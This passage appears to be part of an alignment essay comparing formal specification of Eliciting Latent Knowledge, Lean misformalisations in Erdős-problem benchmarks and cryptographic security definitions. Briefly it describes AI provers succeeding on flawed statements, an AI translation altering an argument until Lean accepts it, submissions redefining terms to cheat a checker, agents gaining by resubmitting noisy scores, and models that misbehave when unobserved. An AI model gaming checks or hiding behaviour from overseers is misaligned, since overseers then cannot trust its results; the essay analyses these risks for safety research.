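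### How well the formal version matches the original

| Part of the statement | Christiano and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | A network architecture, loss function and training algorithm | A causal influence diagram, the variables developers can see, and the conditions they can train in |
| Permitted resources | About as much computing as ordinary training | A score based only on observable variables, with no limit on computing |
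| Test for success | Never gives an answer that the network unambiguously knows is worse | Always gives the most probable answer according to the agent's own model |

The formal version captures the first round of the game very well, because it explains why perfect training data cannot separate the two reporters. It also covers the attempts to improve the data by using a person who operates the vault or a person with AI assistants. Both are evaluators, and the theorem applies to each as long as they would still make a mistake somewhere.

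The framework of Friedl and colleagues cannot express most of the later rounds. It represents an agent by what the agent does under each change in the world, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same agent, and a penalty cannot depend on which internal results a reporter uses. It also assumes that agents make the best possible use of their models, which leaves out the computation that inference requires. The framework therefore cannot be used to ask whether translation is simpler or faster than simulation, a question that took up much of the 2021 work.

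The largest omission is ontology identification. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model and the real world contain the same variables, and that every question names one of them, a limitation they acknowledge. If the predictor already has a variable called "diamond in the room", a direct translator only needs to look it up. By the reasoning of Christiano and colleagues, a simple penalty on complexity or computing time might then be enough to favour honesty. The breaker defeated those penalties by making translation difficult, which the formal version's assumptions rule out.

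The two tests for success also differ. If an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is safe, the formal definition requires it to answer "yes", although the owner would surely want to hear about the 40% chance that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues note that reading the question as a request for a probability would require a different definition of honesty. Their test is stricter than the original in borderline cases. An agent that gives an answer it considers 49% likely instead of one it considers 51% likely is dishonest by their definition, but Christiano and colleagues would probably not count this as a clear failure.

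A solution to the formal problem would probably not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, because it might work only when people and the AI system already share their concepts, and it could cost far more than ordinary training. Friedl and colleagues suggest extending their framework to agents whose models differ, but warn that even defining ELK may be hard there, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question refers to something that has no counterpart in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues had expected a difficulty of this sort, and doubted that anyone would formally define the problem before solving it.

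## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

Friedl and colleagues proved correct theorems about a problem that leaves out part of what Christiano and colleagues wanted to solve. Mathematicians now meet this kind of gap constantly, because AI systems search for proofs of thousands of formal statements. A formal statement that differs from the question its author meant to express is called a misformalisation. It can give the search an easier way to succeed, so Goodhart's law applies to statements as well as to scores.

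### What a checked proof establishes

Lean users write both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody has to read it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. To learn what those lines prove, a reader only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

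Developers found flaws in proof checkers, including Lean, in 2026, and more surely remain. Epoch AI expects these flaws to let through very few false proofs, and thinks people would recognise those fairly easily. Mismatches between the formal statement and the original question are much more common, and Lean cannot detect them because it is given only the formal statement and its proof.

Some mismatches come from Lean's own conventions. Every function in Lean has to return a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of Lean problems that Google DeepMind maintains, gives the example of a definition meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. But in Lean, x² + x + 1 also has a coefficient of x³, which is 0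 and therefore even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a proof in English is right. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They say the Lean proof does not match the written one. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof is itself a proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI proved the project's own version of the statement, changing only details such as notation.

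Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every text faithfully. This matters less for a single question whose author can say which reading they meant.

### The wrong version of problem 124

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that Erdős stated some of them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

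In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, on several open problems overnight. Aristotle proved problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections in 1997. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on the Xena Project's blog that December, Alexeev attached an "asterisk" to the result because Erdős had probably intended a different problem.

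In the version that Aristotle proved, you choose some whole numbers as bases, each at least 3, and list all the powers of each base, including 1. The fractions 1/(d − 1), added up over all the bases d, must come to at least 1. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries in the list. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, and their list begins

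1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49.

A known result called Brown's criterion settles the question. If no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, sums of entries reach every whole number. The list always passes this test:

1. Let x be any entry. For each base d, the earlier powers of d are 1, d, d² and so on, and the next power of d is at least x.
2. Those earlier powers add up to (next power − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
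3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) come to at least 1, so the earlier entries for all the bases add up to at least x − 1.

The harder problem comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li. In that version, each base's powers can start at a higher exponent, so the 1s are missing and Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. Alexeev thinks this conjecture is still open. Erdős changed the conditions when he restated the problem shortly before his death, and may not have noticed how easy it had become.

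The Lean theorem is stronger than the conjecture as stated on Bloom's site but weaker than the 1996 conjecture, so two descriptions of it that seem to conflict are both right. Alexeev called it a faithful version of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page", meaning the page on Bloom's site, while the mathematician Terence Tao said that Aristotle had solved a "weaker version of the problem". Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes both. Someone who compared the Lean code only with the website would have found nothing seriously wrong.

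The Lean statement had its own fault, an extra condition nobody had intended, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. When the news broke, Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy", according to Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users.

### Problem 741 and the meaning of density

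A question can also have several faithful translations with different answers. In Problem 741, A is a set of whole numbers such that the sums of two members of A have positive density. The question is whether you can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density.

Density is the share of all whole numbers that a set contains, but for some sets this share never settles on one value. For example, the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999 but just over five ninths of those up to 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between about these two values as the range grows. This set has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no exact density.

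In a note in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that a Google DeepMind prover disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the version with lower density remains open. The answer to Erdős's question therefore depends on what he meant by "density", which he didn't define. Lean's kernel accepts both the disproof and the proof, because each is valid for its own formal statement.

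The same note shows how much a reported count of solved problems can depend on how the problems are interpreted. The prover attempted Lean statements of 353 Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine cover seven distinct problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom regard only four of them as unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the prover settled only a variant of the problem.

People who grade proofs written in English face the same difficulty. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on hundreds of Erdős problems listed as open. Their graders judged 137 of 200 solutions fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but the team counted only 13 problems as addressed, nine of which had solutions in older papers. A Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) pointed out that formalising them would help separate the correct solutions from the flawed ones, but would not help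 decide whether the solutions proved anything interesting.

### How statements go wrong

The Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations, which the paper *Formal Conjectures* sorts by the source of the error.

| Where the fault lay | Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | 9 | Misplaced brackets change what a limit applies to |
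| Translation into Lean | Semantic | 103 | The definition that no polynomial could meet |
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | 140 | The code omits a condition that the text includes |
| Text leaves something out | Implicit convention | 23 | The author means "for every large enough N" but doesn't write it |
| Text is wrong | Reporting | 15 | A later paper has "equal to" where the original had "at most" |
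| Text is wrong | Mathematical | 1 | Problem 728, as Erdős stated it |

About 87% of these are translation errors, which a Lean expert can often fix by comparing the code with the text. Fixing the others takes someone who knows the subject. The true proportions may be different, because these are only the errors that people noticed. A definition that nothing satisfies is obvious as soon as a prover tries it, but a theorem slightly weaker than its author intended can go unnoticed for years.

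The goal of Problem 728 is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than some multiple of log n. Here n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Setting a and b both equal to n solves it immediately, because both products are then n! × n!. Erdős had left out an upper limit that keeps a + b close to n, and with that limit the problem is no longer trivial.

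A missing condition can also make a true result look false. In 1994, Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian disproved problem 56 with a counterexample that had one parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their proof, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2, because the conjecture's statement had left a necessary condition more or less implicit.

A small share of faulty statements can produce a large share of the apparent successes. Suppose 5% of a collection's open problems have a fault that makes them easy, and a prover solves half of these and 2% of the sound ones. In a collection of 1,000 problems, it solves 25 faulty problems and 19 sound ones, so more than half of its results prove something other than what was meant. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to reread the formal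 statement.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures use this effect to find mistakes. They regularly run provers on the whole collection to try to prove and disprove each statement, and most of the results they inspect reveal misformalisations. They also attach simple test statements to new definitions. For example, a test that x² + x + 1 satisfies the polynomial definition would have exposed the fault at once. Such tests and basic facts about the definitions together make up 36% of the collection. Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must also approve every new entry.

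Errors still get through. An audit of 100 statements from an early release found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the intended meaning but were no easier, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample included many simple test statements and no open problems, so the error rate may differ for research questions. *Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as a minimum because the auditors may have missed some errors.

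### Epoch AI's procedure

Bloom and the research group Epoch AI built the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, which is a good example for anyone who wants to give formal questions to a capable AI system. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

Where a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom first picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This makes a repeat of problem 124 less likely, because a prover cannot get credit for an easier version.

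Bloom then reviewed the statements. Formal Conjectures already had Lean versions of 50 of the 68 problems, and where it offered several for one, he selected the most representative. An AI system translated the other 18, and he checked each translation against the original problem. Epoch AI cautioned that its staff were not Lean experts and that these 18 could contain errors, and said it was looking for further reviewers.

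The last safeguard is a program called Comparator, which the organisation that develops Lean designed to resist cheating. It receives the trusted statement and the AI system's submission, and it works roughly as follows:

1. It compiles the two separately, each in an isolated environment.
2. It checks that the submission proves the identical statement, and that every definition behind the statement is identical too.
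3. It rejects any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, including the placeholder that Lean users write for a missing proof.
4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, without relying on any checks the AI system made.

The check on definitions matters because a submission could change what a theorem means without changing its wording. If it redefined "prime" as "equal to 2", a theorem about all primes would cover only the number 2. Adamczewski and Bloom note that users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment. Users also have to trust Bloom's judgement, because Comparator would enforce a misformalised statement just as strictly as a correct one.

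A model can succeed by proving either a conjecture or its negation, so even a false conjecture can be resolved. In the first results, from September 2026, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. These included problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 at age 18.

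Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release that month. This figure counts solutions by anyone at any cost, so it can't be compared directly with the 3%.

Even a faithful formal statement can leave out part of what its proof shows. Problem 74 is whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists for every function that tends to infinity, however slowly. Astra's Lean proof establishes only that there is at least one function for which no such graph exists. Adamczewski and Bloom think that the argument works for a specific function, log n / log log n, but the formal statement did not require one, so a reader who saw only the Lean theorem would miss this.

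### Proofs that arrive faster than people can check them

Bloom could review statements one at a time because there were only 68 conjectures. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explained that AI-written Lean code gives strong evidence only after certain tests, which in many cases nobody had yet done systematically for OpenAI's release.

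In December, *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reported on HumanLean, which flags mismatches in AI proofs, and on a test of nine papers that found no errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If 14% of papers had a faulty statement, as in the audit of Formal Conjectures, a sample of nine would contain none about a quarter of the time.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, list specification among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof-solving. Half a century ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They now argue that a flood of unread papers will exhaust the attention this process needs. They go too far in calling automated proof a dead end, since it has settled questions that mathematicians cared about for decades. But attention limits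 how many statements people can check. A statement takes far less time to read than its proof, but the reader still has to know what the question was for.

### Alignment research with a score

The closest equivalent to this procedure in alignment is an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Parts of the design, such as the fixed training budget and the hidden benchmark, serve the same purpose as Epoch AI's safeguards.

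Their scoring rule uses a geometric mean, which closes another loophole by rewarding even progress. A method that closes half the gap on each of two benchmarks scores 0.5. One that closes 90% of the first gap and 10% of the second has the same ordinary average but scores only 0.3.

However, the study has no equivalent of the kernel, which accepts a proof only if it is valid, no matter how many attempts came before it. Benchmark scores vary from run to run, so some agents could gain by resubmitting an unchanged method. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical submissions will beat the average by about 3 points. Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the winning method, and the hidden benchmark also helps.

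It is harder to correct for what the measures leave out. An agent that stops a model from lying under pressure has solved a faithful version of a narrow problem, but reading the result as "AI agents can fix deception" replaces that problem with a broader one. Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten failures, which the study's title calls "well-characterized". Success on them is good evidence that agents can do this sort of research, but it tells us little about failures that nobody has a test for, such as a strategy that a model would follow only when it was sure no one was watching.

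### Alignment research without one

Most alignment research has no such score, so somebody has to judge how much a collection of substitute results shows about a deployed model. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that automating this research is harder than it looks.

This difficulty remains even if the AI researchers are trying to help. Suppose ten AI reviewers read an argument that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If they share the same training and blind spot, all ten will miss it in 20% of cases, and adding more reviewers like them won't help. In mathematics, the kernel catches such flaws in a proof even if all the reviewers share a blind spot.

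Baig, Joren and Benton measured this sort of judgement in *TASTE* (2026) by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

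With only 92 pairs, random guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%. So even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The gap between the best model and humans is less likely to be due to chance. The labels are only a proxy for quality, since experts can agree that a proposal is good and it can later fail. Still, these results give no reason to let current models decide which alignment problems are worth posing, even though models of the same generation have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

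In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking about the arguments. He argues for automating the checkable research first. Its results, such as better ways to detect a model that is deceiving its overseers, could then make it safer to rely on AI for conceptual research.

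The plan makes good use of what AI systems already do well, but its weakness is that the two sorts of research are hard to keep apart. Before an agent can run an experiment on deception, somebody has to decide what counts as deception, and neither an experiment nor a proof can show that the decision was right. The plan therefore works best if people keep making such decisions themselves for as long as models are poor at it. A bad definition does less harm in a repeatable experiment, where researchers can correct it, than in an argument for deploying a powerful system.

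### Writing alignment questions for provers

AI provers are now strong enough that alignment researchers could try to use them directly. One proposal is to write a bank of formal alignment questions for provers to work through, as they do with the Erdős problems. The first step, writing the questions, proved difficult because Lean lacked the definitions they needed.

Mathematicians built Lean's library for mathematics, but it has gaps even there. *Formal Conjectures* includes 251 files of definitions and minor results that its problems need and the library lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom could only use problems they could state with the library's definitions or short additions to them. A formal question about whether an agent manipulates its overseers would first need definitions of an agent, an overseer and manipulation. Each definition can be wrong in all the ways a statement can, and researchers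 don't agree on what the correct version would be. The safety specifications in guaranteed safe AI have the same problem.

Some alignment questions can be formalized with what Lean's library already covers. Kwa and colleagues' claims about noisy scores, for example, use only ordinary probability. One of their examples gives the limit of the expected true value as 0, when it is 1. A prover would have failed to show that the limit is 0, and a good one could have disproved it. Theorists could use provers this way today, though the corrected limit is no more informative about trained models than the original.

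For most other questions, the definitions have to come first. Worley's first condition for alignment, for example, takes one line to write in Lean. Suppose somebody adds it to a question bank and asks whether a single AI could be aligned with everyone at once. A prover would almost immediately find a proof that it could, by choosing an AI that gives every option the same value. The kernel and Comparator would both accept the proof, but it would be worthless, because an AI indifferent to everything has no reason to do what anybody wants.

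The methods of Formal Conjectures would catch this mistake. The author of a definition can write down test statements before posing any hard questions:

- An AI that is indifferent to everything is not aligned with a person who has preferences.
- An AI may prefer one option to another when the person is indifferent between them.
- At least one AI that is useful for some task satisfies the definition.

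Worley's formula fails the first two of these tests. One possible test for a definition of manipulation is whether it covers building an arm to press the shutdown button after bad news. Soares and colleagues' formal description would have failed that test.

Provers can help find further tests. An author can check whether anything satisfies a definition. That check would have exposed the problem with Friedl and colleagues' capability condition when the utility includes a fallible evaluator's marks. The author can also look for the simplest system that satisfies the definition and see what it does. If that system is useless or dangerous, the author has found a gap before building on the definition. If it looks harmless, someone who knows the problem still has to read the definition and decide whether it captures the original worry, as Bloom did with the Erdős problems. Bloom could consult Erdős's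 papers, but an author defining manipulation may have only a few examples and a rough sense of what they have in common.

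## How cryptography moved from vague worries to definitions

Someone trying to define manipulation from a handful of examples is in much the same position as cryptographers in the 1970s, who are Christiano's main precedent for working on a problem before it is precise. As he describes it, they began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into definitions. Cryptographers still return to stories when they need a new definition. Christiano accepts that most theoretical computer scientists quickly get past the stage of working from stories, but he attributes that partly to taste. He also notes that very few people work on alignment this way, so it isn't clear that the stage is taking unusually long in alignment.

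### A leak in a card game

In 1979, Adi Shamir, Ron Rivest and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of the RSA cipher, worked out how two people could play poker at a distance without a dealer. Each card is a number x. A player hides it by choosing a secret number k and calculating x^k mod p, the remainder when x^k is divided by a prime p. If p is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover the card without k.

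Richard Lipton found a way to cheat anyway. Some numbers are squares modulo p and others are not, and anyone can quickly test which. The method only works if k is odd, and raising a number to an odd power never changes whether it is a square. With p = 11 and k = 3, for example:

| Card | Hidden card | Squares modulo 11? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Neither |
| 3 | 5 | Both |
| 4 | 9 | Both |
| 5 | 4 | Both |
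| 6 | 7 | Neither |

A player can therefore tell whether the number representing a hidden card is a square. If squares are more common among the high cards than the low ones, this helps the player bet.

The poker scheme meets the obvious definition of a secure cipher, which is that an attacker cannot recover the whole message. A cipher that hides the first half of every message and sends the second half openly also meets this definition.

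Voting shows how much damage a leak can do. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Suppose people encrypt their votes with an election office's public key, and the same vote always produces the same encrypted text.

| Voter | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|
| Amy | 7F3A |
| Bill | C210 |
| Carol | 7F3A |

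An observer who cannot decrypt anything still knows that Amy and Carol voted alike. Because the key is public, the observer can also encrypt "yes", compare the result with the table, and learn every vote.

### Semantic security

In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali set out to hide all such partial information, and the poker game was one of their applications. Claude Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s. It requires zero mutual information between the message and the encrypted text, the same condition that protects the device with the leaking radio signal. No public-key cipher can meet it, because an attacker with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message in every possible way and look for a match.

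Goldwasser and Micali therefore limited the attacker to a feasible amount of computing. Let m be the message and f(m) any fact about it, such as its first letter. Let p be the probability of the most likely value of f(m), so someone who has not seen the encrypted text can guess the fact correctly with probability p at best. A cipher has semantic security if, for every source of messages, every f and every efficient attacker A,

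Pr[A(E(m)) = f(m)] ≤ p + ε(k).

Here E(m) is the encrypted message, and A also knows the public key. The key has length k, and ε(k) is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c. If 60% of people vote yes, an observer who always guesses "yes" is right 60% of the time. If the encryption meets the definition, seeing an encrypted vote can improve on this by only a negligible amount.

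Because the definition applies to every f, it covers Lipton's squares, the unprotected half of a message and any leak that nobody has thought of yet, which is what Wentworth wants from a true name.

An equivalent definition uses a guessing game, which is usually easier to work with:

1. A referee creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
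3. The referee tosses a fair coin to get b, which is 0 or 1, and gives the attacker the encryption of m_b.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is

2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1.

An attacker's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always winning. The cipher is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible. In the voting example, the attacker submits "yes" and "no", encrypts "yes" and compares the result with the ciphertext it receives, so its advantage is 1. Every public-key cipher that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext fails this way, so a secure one has to use randomness.

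An attacker who can break either definition can also break the other. Winning the guessing game breaks semantic security because it reveals a fact about the message, namely which of the two it is, that a blind guess gets right only half the time. Conversely, suppose an attacker learns some easily computed fact f(m) with probability p + δ, where p is the best chance of guessing it without the encrypted text. A player in the guessing game can draw two messages m₀ and m₁ at random, run this attacker on the encrypted text, and answer 1 if the output equals f(m₁). If the text encrypts m₁, the output matches with probability p + δ. If it encrypts m₀, the output is independent of m₁ and matches with probability at most p. The player's advantage is therefore at least δ.

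Goldwasser and Micali also showed that the definition could be satisfied, by building a cipher that meets it. The cipher uses the property Lipton had exploited. Testing for squares is easy modulo a prime, but it seems to be very hard modulo the product of two large primes unless you know the primes. The sender picks a random square to send a 0, and to send a 1 picks a random non-square that the known quick tests cannot distinguish from a square. Only someone who knows the two primes can read the bits. The encrypted messages are much longer than the originals. With a 2,048-bit product, a single 8-bit letter takes 16,384 bits to send.

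### What the attacker may ask for

The game in this form lets the attacker encrypt anything but never see a decryption, though real attackers sometimes can. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* recounts an early case. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in his system could also factor a large number n, which people believe to be infeasible. Rivest soon pointed out that factoring n would be much easier for an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a text the attacker had chosen.

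Rabin's system encrypts m as m² mod n, so decrypting means finding a square root. Suppose n is 77 and the attacker picks 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, so the attacker asks the user to decrypt 23. The user may answer 45, because 45² also leaves 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7. The attacker has now factored n and can decrypt any message encrypted with it. If the user answers 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again.

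The attack uses Rabin's own proof. He had shown that anyone who can find these square roots can factor n, and the user can find them. Cryptographers responded with stronger versions of the guessing game that allow chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker may have any text decrypted except the one in question. They did not settle on the strongest standard form until the early 1990s.

### Cheating and learning nothing

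In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff precisely defined two other informal ideas. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim through a conversation. The idea that the prover cannot cheat became soundness, which means that no strategy can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than a small probability. The idea that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true became zero knowledge. However the verifier behaves, some efficient program must be able to produce, without the prover's help, conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones.

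For example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would answer correctly in all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. If they differ, her answers always match his coin tosses, so he could have written out the whole conversation himself. He becomes convinced that the colours differ but doesn't learn which ball is which colour.

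Each of these definitions replaces a question about what somebody learns with a comparison between two situations, one with the secret information and one without it. Cryptographers later also defined program obfuscation by a comparison.

### A proof about SSH and an attack outside it

SSH, or Secure Shell, is a protocol for logging in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. In February 2002, Wei Dai described an attack that could reveal which of two chosen messages a connection carried. Doing so wins the guessing game, although it would rarely help a real attacker. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) proposed small changes to the protocol and proved that the changed versions protect both the privacy and the integrity of messages against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

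In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, showed how to recover parts of messages the attacker knew nothing about. SSH sends data in packets, and the first 32 bits of each packet give its length, in encrypted form. At the end comes a tag that exposes tampering. The server has to decrypt the length before it knows where the packet ends, so it acts on the length before it can check the tag. The basic attack has four steps:

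1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from somebody's connection and sends it as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as a length.
3. The attacker sends random blocks until the server has received that much data, checks the tag and reports an error.
4. The attacker counts the blocks to find the length, and from it works out 32 bits of the original message.

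Against a server that accepts any length, this attack always works but takes about 134 million blocks on average. OpenSSH, by far the most common SSH program, rejected implausible lengths immediately, which cut the chance of success to about 2^−18, or 1 in 262,144. That is still far more likely than a blind guess at 32 bits, which is right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Another version of the attack recovered 14 bits with probability 2^−14, or 1 in 16,384. A blind guess would succeed just as often, but unlike someone guessing, the attacker can tell when the bits are right. Each attempt breaks the connection, so a practical attack needs a program that keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret, such as a password.

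OpenSSH's developers, who complained that they had not received the technical details, at first judged the attack substantially similar to the weakness known since 2002. But not all the repairs for that weakness stopped the new attack. Albrecht and colleagues found that one version with a security proof would have been at least as vulnerable as the original if added to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An attacker could win the guessing game against it every time.

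The attack exploited details missing from the proof's model rather than a false step in the proof. Bellare and colleagues had modelled decryption as a single operation that takes a complete packet and returns either the message or one standard error. Their model had no length field, and its attacker could neither deliver a packet in pieces nor tell one kind of error from another. They modelled the result of decryption but left out what an outsider can observe while a computer carries it out.

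A stronger theorem in the same kind of model would not have helped. Encrypting the message first and then calculating the tag from the encrypted text has a general proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Albrecht and colleagues point out that this construction would still be vulnerable if the length stayed encrypted. Without the length checks, the attack would always succeed.

In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) responded with a model that includes these features of SSH and lets the attacker deliver data in fragments. They proved that SSH is secure in this model when it switches its cipher to counter mode, under reasonable assumptions about the cipher and the tag. They wrote that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis, which seems fair, since the theorem still holds but no longer supports the conclusion people wanted to draw about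 real connections. In *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Analysis of SSH*, Benčina, Dowling and colleagues (2025) found that existing studies of SSH's newer, quantum-resistant version still either covered only part of the protocol or used security models that don't suit it.

### The argument over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have long criticised the way cryptographers talk about such results. They call "provable security" an oxymoron because nobody can be certain that communications are secure, but they think it would be wrong to reject proofs for that reason.

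MIRI draws on their work to explain how security proofs can fall short. Most are conditional, showing only that breaking the system would also solve some problem that people believe is hard but have not proved to be. The formal requirements may leave out something the attacker can do, as happened with Rabin's system and SSH. The proof can also be wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of a key theorem. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, and two years later Hwang and colleagues easily broke the signature scheme.

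Koblitz and Menezes have also stressed that a correct proof may guarantee very little at the key lengths people use. Suppose a proof turns any attack into a method of factoring n that takes 2^40 times as long as the attack. If factoring n takes 2^112 steps, the proof rules out only attacks of fewer than 2^72 steps.

Oded Goldreich, a theorist at the Weizmann Institute, replied that they had confused a method with a label. The method consists of clear definitions and rigorous inference, and Goldreich found no insight into it in their critique. He compared them unfavorably with post-modern critics of modernity, who he thought had offered some insight.

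Callas (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, makes a broader complaint than Koblitz and Menezes, that cryptographers have no formal definition of security. Callas cites SSH and likens indistinguishability to identifying a duck by its quack and webbed feet. This goes too far, because the guessing game is a formal definition and detects leaks that "the attacker cannot recover the message" misses. But it defines security against an attacker with stated powers, and people who advertise a system as "provably secure" tend to leave out that condition. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), in *Provable Security in the Real World*, are more moderate. They think provable security is important in designing systems, but that attackers can still succeed by means outside the formal analysis. Paterson and Watson had seen this happen with SSH, where they helped to find the attack.

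### A reason for pessimism

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Dai said he had become much more pessimistic about alignment because of the comparison with cryptography, and asked why Christiano hadn't. Dai's home page lists encryption protocols, a company that makes SSH software, and posts on AI safety.

In earlier discussions, Dai had noted that cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into definitions such as the strongest guessing game and then to find ciphers that met them. The earliest public-key ciphers in use all turned out to be breakable, although later ones built on them. Dai worried that alignment could take even longer, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments are harder to run. Dai also feared that ideas in roughly the right area might be worse than none if they made people feel safe enough to build more powerful AI.

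Dai also compared security proofs with proofs that an algorithm gives correct answers, which seem to fail less often. People can find many incorrect algorithms just by running them, and "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Dai thought that a proof of AI safety would be worse off than a security proof, because mistakes would be harder to find by running the system and "safe" would be harder to define than "secure".

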